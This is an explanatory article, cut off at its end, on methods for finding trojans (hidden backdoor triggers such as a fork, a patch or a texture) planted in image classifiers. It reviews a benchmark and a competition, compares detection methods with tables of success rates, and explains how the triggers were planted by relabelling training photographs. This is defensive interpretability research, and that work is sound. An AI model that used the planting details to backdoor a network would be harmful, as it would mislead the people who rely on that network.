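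The two scales are not quite comparable, because a person's answer is either right or wrong, while CLIP's score is the confidence it assigns to the right answer. If CLIP gave the right answer 30% and each of the other seven options 10%, it would score 30%, even though the right answer was its top choice. Counting CLIP's top choices would have been a fairer comparison. The difference in scoring can't explain the fork result, however, because an option with 5% confidence can't be the top choice among eight.

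CLIP also dates from 2021, so its failure is weak evidence about newer models. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* describes a related task in which people match images that strongly activate one unit of a network to visual explanations of that unit. When an image-similarity model did the matching instead, its scores correlated highly with the participants' scores. But the natural trigger questions required naming an object, such as a fork, which is a different task from matching two sets of images.

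### Naming the four secret triggers

The second challenge dropped the survey and the list of options. Under the rules, contestants had to name the triggers of the four secret trojans "by any means necessary", with one guess for each. They also had to submit their code and briefly explain how they had arrived at their guesses. Everyone who correctly named a trigger would share a $1,000 prize for it.

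This challenge was closer to real debugging because contestants did not know the answers and could not tune their methods to them. But the organisers had told them that all four triggers were universal natural features, and had named the four target classes. Someone debugging an unfamiliar network would first have to work out which of the 1,000 classes, if any, a trojan targeted.

Lucky guesses are much less of a problem in the competition than in the survey. Even a contestant who suspected that the triggers came from COCO's 80 object categories would have only a 1 in 80 chance of guessing a given trigger at random. Deciding what counts as a correct name is the difficult part.

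The organisers used their own judgement to decide whether a guess counted as finding the trojan. In the competition's report, Casper and colleagues mark every guess with a tick or a cross but give no rule for near misses. The organisers accepted two loose answers, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", both from Yun and colleagues. They marked another team's "Christmas tree" for the potted plant wrong. Most of the other wrong guesses, such as "barrel" and "basket" for the carrot, were not close.

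Accepting "wooden spoon" seems reasonable, since a wooden spoon is a spoon. "Flowerpot" is more debatable, because it names the container but not the plant. Under strict marking, Yun and colleagues would have had two correct answers instead of four and dropped from joint first place to fourth. The highest possible score is four, so accepting or rejecting one word changes a contestant's score by a quarter of the maximum.

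The organisers could have settled such cases by testing the network on photographs of empty flowerpots and of plants growing in the ground, and counting how often it classified each kind as "punching bag", the target class. If empty pots were enough to set off the trojan, "flowerpot" would be a good description of the trigger, perhaps better than "potted plant". The organisers knew which object their detector had looked for when they relabelled the training photographs, but that doesn't show which part of those photographs the network learned to react to.

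## How do the methods look for a natural trigger?

Someone who suspects the label "cicada" still has to work out that the trigger is a fork. The nine methods in the original benchmark and the four new ones in the competition's report all start from the target class and look for something that makes the network give that label. Most generate an image of it, but SNAFUE searches a large collection of photographs and TextCAVs searches a list of words.

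All the methods face two difficulties. First, a network that gives the label "cicada" to images containing the trigger also gives it to photographs of cicadas, so a method that looks for whatever makes that label more likely may return a cicada instead of the trigger. Second, neural networks respond strongly to some patterns that look like noise to people, so a method may return one that nobody can name.

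### Optimising a patch pixel by pixel

Several of the methods build on the adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017. A program starts with a small square of random pixels and pastes it into a photograph. It then computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the network's loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The program adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss and repeats the process with other photographs. It ends up with a patch δ that roughly minimises

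average of ℓ(t, F(A(x, δ))) + λ · TV(δ),

where ℓ, F and t are the loss, the network and the target class as before, and A pastes the patch into a picture x at a random place after randomly distorting it. TV is the total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much it counts. This second term discourages speckle.

The patch has to work on any background because the pictures and positions keep changing. That suits a universal trigger, but it doesn't make the patch readable. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) shows a patch of this kind that makes a network mistake bees for flies. It is full of high-frequency patterns and contains no recognisable object.

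The procedure closely resembles how Casper and colleagues planted the patch trojans, but it is less like how they planted the fork trojan. The network learned the fork trojan from whole photographs, in which the fork usually lay beside food, and a fork on a pasted square lacks that setting. Even in whole photographs, a realistic fork usually fails to produce the answer "cicada". Optimisation searches for the pattern that produces that answer most effectively, so it can easily arrive at a stronger pattern that nobody planted instead of a fork.

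### TABOR and triggers with a fixed shape

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, search for the trigger's shape and position as well as its colours. They combine each picture x with a pattern Δ by means of a mask M:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ.

The mask M is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. A program adjusts M and the pattern Δ together until the network labels x′ as the target class. This search returns an answer even for a clean network, so Guo and colleagues studied false results on traffic signs and added four penalties to exclude them. Two penalize masks that are large or scattered. The third requires the network to give the correct label when the masked area is blank, because a trigger should not hide the main object. The fourth requires the pattern to produce the target class on its own, with no picture around it.

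These penalties follow from an explicit assumption that triggers are geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of a picture. Most of that assumption fails for a fork, because a mask describes one outline in one place and a fork's outline changes with the camera angle. If the network partly relies on the plate next to the fork, a fork on a blank background may not produce "cicada".

Guo and colleagues also expect planted triggers to nearly always work. Their measure of a recovered trigger's quality penalizes a low attack success rate, so a perfect reconstruction of the fork would score poorly on that part. They exclude natural vulnerabilities from their task, partly because the triggers for these tend to have low success rates. The fork trojan was planted on purpose, but its low success rate makes it more like the vulnerabilities they exclude.

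For the benchmark, Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's results on small triggers and then retuned it for ImageNet. For style trojans, they let the mask cover the whole image. The images TABOR produced still looked like noise.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation starts from random noise instead of photographs and adjusts the entire image to make one chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. To study a class, it maximises the class's logit, the network's raw score for that class before the scores become probabilities. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, recommend logits because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, which reveals little about the class itself.

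Optimising an image without further constraints produces mostly high-frequency noise. Adding a prior, which is a built-in preference for some images over others, reduces this noise. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a spectrum from weak to strong. Weak priors penalise fine detail, or shift and rotate the image at random during optimisation, and what remains comes mainly from the network. A strong prior, such as an image generator, makes the pictures look realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts came from the network and which from the generator. A search through existing photographs is at the far end of the spectrum.

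Casper and colleagues tried four versions of feature visualisation. They drew the image either as a sum of waves (a "Fourier" image) or with a small pattern-producing network. With each method, they visualised either the logit of the target class or ten neurons in the layer before it.

When the logit is visualised with a single image that maximises it, the image will tend to show a cicada rather than the natural trigger, a fork. The network had learned to recognise cicadas long before any forks were relabelled, and most of the pictures labelled "cicada" during fine-tuning still showed the insect.

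The choice of inner neurons may have caused a different problem. Casper and colleagues ran validation images through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target's logit most on average. Few of those images contained a fork, so the activation of a neuron that responds to forks would have been close to zero on most of them, and doubling it would have changed little. This selection probably favours neurons for common features of the target class over neurons for a rare trigger. The more general reason Casper and colleagues give for the poor results is that networks usually represent a feature with a pattern of activity across many neurons.

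### Prototype Generation

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) introduced a version of feature visualisation with deliberately weak priors. It was a response to *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which showed experimentally that feature visualisations can activate a network differently from photographs of the same class. When this happens, the visualisation may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on real inputs.

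Tagade and Rumbelow start with a random image and adjust it until the network is about equally likely to assign it to any class. They then optimise the pixels directly for 512 steps to raise the logit of one class. They add a small penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly resize, shift and rotate the image to discourage patterns that work only in one exact arrangement.

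To check the result, they compared the activity their generated images produced inside a network called ResNet-18 with the average activity for 100 photographs of the same class. The mean rank correlation was 0.54 for the generated images, 0.50 for individual photographs of the class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. They had used the same measure to choose the size of the random changes, but on goldfish, which was not one of the 11 test classes.

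The method can reveal natural vulnerabilities. Its image for "academic gown" included a prominent face, while its image for "mortarboard" had only a weak trace of one. Tagade and Rumbelow predicted that adding a face to a picture of a mortarboard would push the network towards "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The face works much like a natural trigger, because it can change the network's answer even though nobody planted the fault.

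Tagade and Rumbelow define a prototype as an image that combines the features of most inputs in a class. A planted trigger is harder to bring out because it is a minority feature, as a fork is for the class "cicada". In the competition, they found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, including trojans, behind the stronger ordinary features of the class. They therefore switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of how large the numbers are. This presumably reduces the reward for adding more of the strongest feature.

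They also generated several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. Olah and colleagues describe a version that penalises high cosine similarity between any two images in the batch. If one image shows a cicada, the term is meant to push others towards something else that leads to the same label.

This only partly works. Pushing the images to differ can also add unrelated details, so an odd object in one picture out of ten may be the trigger or an artefact. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary class features still dominated the competition images, and that reliable use would probably need larger batches and careful tuning. Weak priors have one advantage for unusual triggers, because no part of the method needs to have already learned what a fork looks like.

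*ProDG* (2026) also aims to explain a network without a dataset. It generates prototypes from the weights of a trained model and is meant for fields such as healthcare, where privacy rules can prevent access to the original images.

### Drawing patches with an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues got a stronger prior from BigGAN, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. BigGAN was trained against a second network, the discriminator, whose task was to tell generated pictures from real ones. The researchers optimise small changes to the latents, the numbers inside BigGAN's intermediate layers, rather than optimising pixels. BigGAN turns the changed latents into a patch, and the program pastes the patch into photographs and measures the loss as before. Casper and colleagues call the results robust feature-level adversaries, abbreviated to RFLA in the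 benchmark.

The generator makes it easier to produce shapes that people can describe. When the goal was to make the network mistake bees for flies, the generator's patch showed coloured circles. Casper and colleagues then pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". The photograph tests whether coloured circles cause the error without relying on the patch that suggested them. An optimised patch's effect could come from a texture people can't see, but the traffic light has only the circles in common with the patch.

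They also added terms to the loss that they call disguises:

penalty = λ₁ · TV + λ₂ · (how fake the patch looks) + λ₃ · (how undecided a second classifier is about it) − λ₄ · (the second classifier's loss for the target class).

The discriminator measures how fake the patch looks. The last term has a minus sign, so it rewards patches that the second classifier does not recognise as the target. Together, the terms favour a patch that looks like a real, recognisable thing other than the target, here a fly. Someone looking for a trojan needs such a patch because the trigger for "cicada" is not a cicada.

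If the trojaned network itself were the second classifier, it might classify a convincing picture of a fork as "cicada", and the penalty would push the search away from the correct answer. Casper and colleagues used separately trained classifiers in their 2021 experiments, which avoids the problem as long as those classifiers do not contain the same trojan.

For the comparison, each of seven variants generated patches for random target classes until 250 were successfully disguised. Of the optimised patches, the plain pixel-level ones raised the network's confidence in the target least. Small photographs of the target class did far worse than any of them, with an average confidence of 0.0024. A small picture of a real object normally has little influence on the network's answer, and an optimised patch can be much stronger than anything that occurs in a photograph.

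The original benchmark included two versions of the method. RFLA-Perturb changes the latents and produces one patch at a time. RFLA-Gen, which Casper and colleagues introduced in the benchmark paper, fine-tunes the generator, so every new random input gives another patch. Producing many patches and keeping the best then takes little compute.

Both versions assume that BigGAN can draw the trigger. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet, which has no "fork" class but has forks in many of its food pictures, so it can probably draw something like a fork. It may draw forks less well than dogs, though, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dogs.

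### RFLA-Gen2 and the use of a clean model

For the competition, Yun and colleagues modified RFLA-Gen into RFLA-Gen2. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes BigGAN to produce patches that make the trojaned network output the target class, with a loss term to keep the patches from resembling the target. RFLA-Gen2 adds a comparison with a clean network.

Planting a trojan can change more than one association. Suppose a network has learned to label photographs of spoons "lawn mower". It may also confuse lawn mowers with ladles and wooden spoons, because these look like the trigger, even though nobody relabelled them. A clean network would be unlikely to make those mistakes. Yun and colleagues therefore compare the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's to find the classes that only the trojaned one confuses with the target class. For natural triggers, they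 check whether the network assigns a generated patch to one of these confused classes. They also rank the patches by the confidence they produce in the target class, and choose the best from several training runs.

This gives the method a second source of evidence. A patch can strongly produce "lawn mower" for many reasons, but a spoon-like trigger becomes a good guess if the network also responds to the patch much as it does to a ladle, and the trojaned network has started to confuse ladles with lawn mowers.

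The check works best when the trigger resembles one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both of the team's loose answers, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are names of ImageNet classes. We would expect this if the team based its guesses on the confused classes, but Casper and colleagues do not say how the team chose its words.

### FEUD

FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion) starts with the plain pixel-level patch and then tries to make it readable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes three stages.

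The first stage estimates the trigger by optimising a patch for the target class, with penalties that reduce the patch's total variation, increase its contrast and keep it from resembling the target. The last penalty requires pictures of the target class, which the user must supply. Moore and Shriver's code takes five images that show the features a network typically uses to recognise the class. By default it produces patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the same size as the benchmark's patch triggers.

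Next, a captioning tool based on CLIP describes the rough patch in a sentence. Finally, a diffusion model redraws the patch with the caption as a guide. Diffusion models create pictures by repeatedly moving an image closer to the kind of image they were trained on. Reese and colleagues conjectured that the model would pick up the meaningful features in a rough patch and turn them into something more natural.

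The final images depend heavily on the middle stage, where the tool writes a caption. For the fork trojan, it described a fork on a plate, so the diffusion model only had to draw that properly. For the donut trojan, it described three donuts in a bag. But for the apple trojan, it returned "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and the final images followed that caption. A realistic picture of the wrong thing may mislead people more than a vague one because it looks finished.

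Some captions seem to describe the target class instead of the trigger. For the jaguar style trojan, whose target class is a breed of dog, the tool described a dog standing in the grass. The penalty for resembling the target had apparently not removed the dog from the patch. The captioning tool also describes what it recognises in a picture, whether or not that part affects the network's answer.

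Reese and colleagues say they developed FEUD mainly to recover patch triggers. Natural triggers still suit its last two stages better than style triggers do. A caption can easily name a fork, and a diffusion model has learned from many pictures of forks, but a texture spread over the entire image gives both steps little usable information.

### SNAFUE

An existing photograph of a fork is easier to recognise than any generated image of one. Some evidence also suggests that photographs explain networks better in general. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that they were far more helpful than feature visualisations for understanding single units in every network tested. The difficulty is deciding which photographs to show.

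SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) uses generated patches to choose natural images as candidate triggers. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) designed it in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* to find "copy/paste attacks", in which pasting one ordinary image into another makes the network give a wrong answer. The benchmark uses it to look for trojans in five steps.

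1. An image generator produces ten adversarial patches for the target class, in the same way as RFLA-Perturb.
2. The program feeds these patches to the network under study and records the activations in the layer just before the output. It does the same for 265,457 small photographs from public datasets. (The sources that Casper and colleagues list add up to 20,000 fewer.)
3. It gives more weight to the patches that fooled the network most. It also gives less weight to activations that vary a lot from patch to patch, since these are unlikely to be what makes the patches work.
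4. It measures the cosine similarity between each photograph and each patch, and keeps the 300 photographs closest to any patch. It leaves out every photograph for which the network ranks the target class among its top ten answers.
5. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 other pictures at random places and keeps the ten that raise the network's confidence in the target class most.

The photographs need to go through the network only once, because the program can reuse their activations for every target class. Most of the computing time goes into generating the patches. The last step also helps to separate causes from coincidences. A photograph that the network labels "cicada" might contain a fork, a plate, some spaghetti and a checked tablecloth, any of which could be the trigger. A small piece of the photograph that still raises the network's score for "cicada" when pasted into a picture of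 a bus is better evidence of what causes the label.

The exclusion rule in step 4 can remove useful photographs of a natural trigger. It is meant to remove photographs that simply look like the target, such as pictures of cicadas. But when a photograph of a fork sets off the trojan, the network classifies it as "cicada", so the rule removes that photograph too. The search would then be left with pictures of forks that did not set off the trojan strongly, along with other things that resemble forks. This follows from the procedure as Casper and colleagues describe it, but they do not measure how many useful photographs the rule removes. Using a clean network's predictions to apply the rule would avoid this problem, because a clean network would not rank "cicada" highly for a fork.

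In the benchmark paper, Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE fails:

- The collection may not contain the trigger at all.
- The search may miss a trigger that is there. When they added the four patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE placed the true one in its top ten in only two cases. The exclusion rule may have contributed, since the network could well label a smiley on its own "bullfrog".
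- The selected photographs may show features of the target class that slipped past the filter. In a search for things that turn a hippopotamus into an "Indian elephant", SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants.
- The ten photographs may have nothing visible in common.
- They may have too much in common. One set contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered.

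The third kind of failure seems to have affected the competition. Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, guessed "barrel" when the trigger for "drum" was a carrot, and "boxing gloves" when the trigger for "punching bag" was a potted plant. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so both are probably ordinary features of the target classes.

Experiments without a trojan suggest how common such distractions are. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on pairs of classes that a network already tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 photographs it selected, 6.9% produced the wrong answer in at least half of the pictures they were pasted into. When the classes were unrelated (clothing as the source, traffic objects as the target), only 1 photograph in 1,000 did. A fork that produces "cicada" in ordinary pictures should therefore stand out from other objects unrelated to cicadas, but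 less so from leaves, bark and other insects, which can also produce that answer.

### TextCAVs

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) scores words by how much the network's answer depends on the things they name. It adapts an earlier method that represents a concept as a direction among a network's activations, called a "concept activation vector". The earlier method needed example photographs of forks to obtain the direction for "fork", but TextCAVs uses only the word and needs no pictures of the trigger, real or generated.

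CLIP converts the word into an embedding, a list of numbers v. The network under study uses a different system for its activations, so the method has to translate v. It runs a set of photographs through both networks and learns a matrix W that approximately maps CLIP's embedding of each photograph to the other network's activations for it. Nicolson and colleagues used a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs to learn W for a standard ResNet-50.

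The program learns W mostly from pictures but then applies it to words, which the network under study cannot process, so there are no correct activations to compare with. Nicolson and colleagues therefore train a second matrix that translates back into CLIP's system, and they add a penalty if a text's embedding changes on the round trip. This prevents W from discarding what the text contains, but it doesn't guarantee a correct translation.

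The sensitivity of class k to the concept is then

S = g · (Wv),

where g is the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activations. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive S means that moving the activations a little in the "fork" direction raises the score for the class. Nicolson and colleagues use the last layer before the output. From there the logit is just a weighted sum of the activations, so g is the list of weights for class k and is the same for every picture. Once W exists, testing a new word therefore takes a few multiplications.

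A ranking by S alone mostly returns what the class normally looks like. For "cellphone", which is the target class of the sandwich trojan, a standard ResNet-50 gives "mp3 player", "phone" and "phone case" as top concepts. A sandwich could be well down the list even in a trojaned network. In the competition, Nicolson therefore ranked the concepts by the difference

S(trojaned network) − S(clean network).

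As an example with invented numbers, suppose that embeddings and activations have only two entries each, where real ones have hundreds or thousands. Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Both networks use this W for simplicity, although in practice each needs its own. Let the gradient for "cicada" be (2, −1) in the clean network and (2, 0) in the trojaned one.

For "fork", with v = (0.2, 0.8), the translation gives

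Wv = (2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8, 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8) = (0.4, 2.6).

The sensitivity is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 2.6 = −1.8 in the clean network and 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 2.6 = 0.8 in the trojaned one. The table also includes two other concepts.

| Concept (invented numbers) | v | Wv | S, clean | S, trojaned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | (0.9, 0.1) | (1.8, 1.2) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Leaf | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
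| Fork | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 2.6) | −1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

In the trojaned network alone, "insect" ranks first and "fork" last. Subtracting the clean network's scores changes the order, because insects also raise that network's "cicada" score, while a fork lowers it.

Nicolson and colleagues tested the method on a fault that closely resembles a natural feature trojan. They took a public set of chest X-rays and removed every patient who had atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, but no medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. In the remaining training data, every patient with atelectasis had a device, so the network could use the device as a shortcut. As with the fork, they altered no pixels, but here they changed which pictures were in the training set instead of changing the labels.

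The researchers, who already knew which fault to expect, then ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports. Of the top 50 for atelectasis, 44 mentioned a device, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. Someone who saw only the biased network's list could not have told how much of the association came from the biased training.

The method assumes that the trigger has a name and the name is on the list. This suits natural triggers such as forks, carrots and chairs, which have common names that appear in many of the captions CLIP learned from. To build a list for ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues asked a language model for things commonly seen around each class, for its visible parts and for broader categories that include it. They then removed near-duplicates and phrases of more than two words. Such a list should include "fork", because several ImageNet classes are foods, but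 it might not include an object that rarely appears near any of the 1,000 classes.

Closely related words are harder to separate. If CLIP gives "fork" and "spoon" similar embeddings, the matrix W will map them to similar directions, and their sensitivities will be similar too. Errors in W also add noise to the ranking. The method is quick enough that a user can partly make up for these problems by testing more words. For example, someone who sees "ladle" and "cutlery" near the top can then try "spoon", "fork" and "knife".

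Someone could also search without a list of candidate triggers. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) proposes starting from a direction in the network's activations and looking for words that describe it. For a trojan, a sensible starting point would be the direction in which the trojaned network's weights for "cicada" differ from the clean network's. However, the paper's own tests use concepts known in advance.

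## What success rates did the methods reach on each type of trojan?

In the original benchmark, survey participants identified natural feature trojans 40% of the time, patch trojans 33% of the time and style trojans 14% of the time, averaged over the nine methods. Blind guessing would score 12.5%. No method averaged above 50% over all 12 trojans.

### The nine methods of 2023

The table gives the identification rates that Casper and colleagues published for each natural trigger, and averages for each type of trojan. In the names of the four feature-visualisation methods, "inner" means inner neurons, "target" means the target logit, and "CPPN" means the pattern-producing network.

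| Method | Patch average | Style average | Fork | Apple | Sandwich | Donut | Natural average | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 1% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 9% | 18% |
| Inner Fourier | 11% | 18% | 6% | 6% | 10% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Target Fourier | 12% | 13% | 10% | 4% | 11% | 17% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner CPPN | 29% | 10% | 39% | 47% | 29% | 17% | 33% | 24% |
| Target CPPN | 62% | 6% | 83% | 69% | 25% | 4% | 45% | 37% |
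| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 98% | 61% | 99% | 61% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 1% | 96% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 71% | 97% | 96% | 45% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 45% | 81% | 49% |

RFLA-Perturb, SNAFUE and RFLA-Gen did best on natural triggers. All three use an image generator, and SNAFUE then shows people real photographs. Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that TABOR or either Fourier method worked. TABOR had the highest average success rate on style trojans, 27%, but its images looked like noise.

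A method can have a high average success rate on the four natural triggers and still fail almost completely on one of them. RFLA-Gen averaged 71%, but only 1% of participants recognised the fork. The plain adversarial patch reached 90% on the fork but at most 6% on each of the others. RFLA-Perturb was the only one of the nine methods to exceed 50% on all four.

How a method draws an image can matter as much as what it optimises for. Target Fourier and Target CPPN both maximise the "cicada" logit, but 10% of participants chose "fork" for Target Fourier's images and 83% did for Target CPPN's. The 83% is surprising because an image that maximises this logit should tend to show a cicada. The images may really have shown the trigger, a fork, or the answer options may have raised the rate, since none of the eight was an insect and something thin and jointed looks more like a fork than like a refrigerator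 or a laptop.

Casper and colleagues conclude that visualising inner neurons works less well than visualising the target logit. Only the CPPN results support this (24% for inner neurons against 37% for the target logit), since both Fourier versions averaged 12%.

Among universal triggers, natural objects were about as easy to identify as patches. Averaged over the nine methods, the success rate was 40% for the natural triggers, all of which are universal, and 43% for the two universal patches (smiley and clownfish). Natural triggers lead patches overall because the other two patches (green star and strawberry) averaged only 24%. Those two are class-universal, meaning they work only on one source class.

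### The 49% record belongs to all nine methods together

In the competition's report, Casper and colleagues write that the 49% success rate entrants had to beat came from the "best method" of 2023. In the original results, 49% is the rate for the nine methods combined, and the best single method, RFLA-Perturb, reached 47%. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* agrees with the original results, telling entrants that combinations of methods succeeded more than any individual one.

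The lead is small and comes entirely from averaging. The next table compares the combination with the best single method for each trojan and repeats the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Identification rate, average of nine methods | Identification rate, best single method | Identification rate, all nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji (patch) | 95.8% | 39% | 97% (Target CPPN) | 70% |
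| Clownfish (patch) | 93.3% | 47% | 93% (RFLA-Perturb) | 73% |
| Green star (patch) | 98.0% | 26% | 73% (Target CPPN) | 55% |
| Strawberry (patch) | 92.0% | 22% | 69% (RFLA-Gen) | 35% |
| Jaguar (style) | 98.1% | 18% | 35% (Target Fourier) | 12% |
| Elephant skin (style) | 100% | 14% | 43% (RFLA-Gen) | 4% |
| Jellybeans (style) | 96.0% | 16% | 45% (TABOR) | 7% |
| Wood grain (style) | 82.0% | 8% | 26% (RFLA-Perturb) | 7% |
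| Fork (natural) | 30.8% | 44% | 98% (RFLA-Perturb) | 88% |
| Apple (natural) | 38.7% | 43% | 97% (SNAFUE) | 94% |
| Sandwich (natural) | 37.2% | 43% | 100% (RFLA-Gen) | 96% |
| Donut (natural) | 42.8% | 28% | 86% (RFLA-Gen) | 45% |

The combination did not beat the best single method on any of the 12 trojans. It came first overall because each single method failed badly on several trojans, while the combination usually included some useful images. The useless images still lowered its success rate. When participants saw only ten images from RFLA-Gen, 86% chose the donut, but when another group saw those ten among 90, only 45% did.

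Someone who knew in advance which method to use for each trojan would have averaged a 72% success rate. Casper and colleagues recommend building a toolbox of methods rather than looking for one that always works, and the 72% average is a rough sign of how much such a toolbox could help. But a person debugging a real network doesn't know the trigger, so they can't tell which method's images to trust.

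### Saliency methods and an edge detector

Before testing the nine methods, Casper and colleagues tried 16 saliency methods on an easier task. A saliency method takes one picture and marks the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. The picture must contain the trigger, so the researchers supplied 100 pictures with the trojan patches pasted in. They then measured the correlation between each method's map and the true position of the patch, both for a ResNet-50 and for an older network, VGG-19, with the same patch trojans.

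The methods were compared with an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. The only method that consistently beat it was occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

Five of the six successful methods work by altering the picture and observing the result, as occlusion does. Of the ten methods based on gradients, only the simplest, called "saliency", was among the six. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large features and sets of features. The test covered only patch trojans, so it did not measure how well the methods find natural feature trojans, such as one triggered by a fork.

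### One entry beat the record in 2024

MIT CSAIL congratulates four "successful entries" in the main challenge and ranks them by identification rate:

1. RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues), with a new record
2. FEUD (Moore and colleagues)
3. TextCAVs (Nicolson)
4. Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow)

Only RFLA-Gen2 beat the 49% mark, so "successful" cannot mean that all four entries did. RFLA-Gen2 scored at least seven percentage points higher than RFLA-Gen, the method it modifies. FEUD came second with an average of 45%, slightly below what RFLA-Perturb had reached on its own in 2023. TextCAVs and Prototype Generation ranked lower.

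UNIST (2024), the winning team's university, announced the victory without giving a score and credited it partly to careful tuning of the method's settings. Some of that tuning may have fitted the method to the 12 public triggers, but the team also named the four secret triggers without having their answers to tune against.

### FEUD's score for each trigger

FEUD's developers published its identification rate for every trojan. The middle column summarises the method's captions, which are in Moore and Shriver's code repository.

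| Trigger | What the caption described | Identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | A clownfish in water | 92% |
| Green star | A green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar | A dog on grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | A plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybeans | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
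| Wood grain | Birds on a branch | 5% |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

FEUD averaged 59% on patch trojans, 63% on natural feature trojans and 12.5% on style trojans. Among the four natural feature triggers, it scored between 76% and 88% on three and almost completely failed on the apple. In the competition's report, Casper and colleagues still judge FEUD's images the most realistic of any entry.

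The style average equals the rate for blind guessing only by coincidence. FEUD's success rate was 5% on both elephant skin and wood grain, so its images for these trojans must have led most people to wrong options. Some of the images may have shown surroundings of the target class, which is ice cream for elephant skin and the capuchin, a monkey that lives in trees, for wood grain.

FEUD starts from an adversarial patch, so its success rates can be compared with those of the plain adversarial patch from 2023. FEUD's rate was higher on the sandwich (88%, up from 3%), the donut (76%, up from 6%) and the smiley (82%, up from 26%). It was lower on the strawberry (17%, down from 49%), whose caption left out the kind of fruit, and on the green star (45%, down from 63%), whose caption was correct. FEUD also optimises its patches with different penalties, so the redrawing may not account for all of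 these differences.

### Guesses at the four secret triggers

The next table lists the guesses from the second challenge, with the organisers' marks in brackets and each contestant's secret-trigger count in the last column.

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon (✓) | Carrot (✓) | Chair (✓) | Flowerpot (✓) | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon (✓) | Carrot (✓) | Chair (✓) | Potted plant (✓) | 4 |
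| FEUD | Spoon (✓) | Basket (✗) | Chair (✓) | Potted plant (✓) | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon (✓) | Carrot (✓) | Chair (✓) | Christmas tree (✗) | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon (✓) | Barrel (✗) | White dog (✗) | Boxing gloves (✗) | 1 |

Contestants got 15 of the 20 trigger names right, more than the survey results would suggest. Prototype Generation came last in the survey, yet its developers correctly named three triggers. TextCAVs came third in the survey but tied for first at naming triggers.

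Survey participants saw a fixed set of images or words for each trojan, while a contestant could rerun the method, discard whatever obviously belonged to the target class and follow up a hunch. TextCAVs benefits from this more than most methods because it is quick to rerun with new words, and Nicolson and colleagues cite the four correct answers as a sign of its potential for interactive debugging.

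SNAFUE, by contrast, averaged 77% on the public natural triggers in 2023, but Nguyen, who used it in the competition, named only one secret trigger. This may be partly because Nguyen had no list of options to rule out an answer like "barrel", but the triggers and the people running the method also differed.

### Strongly planted trojans were not easier to find

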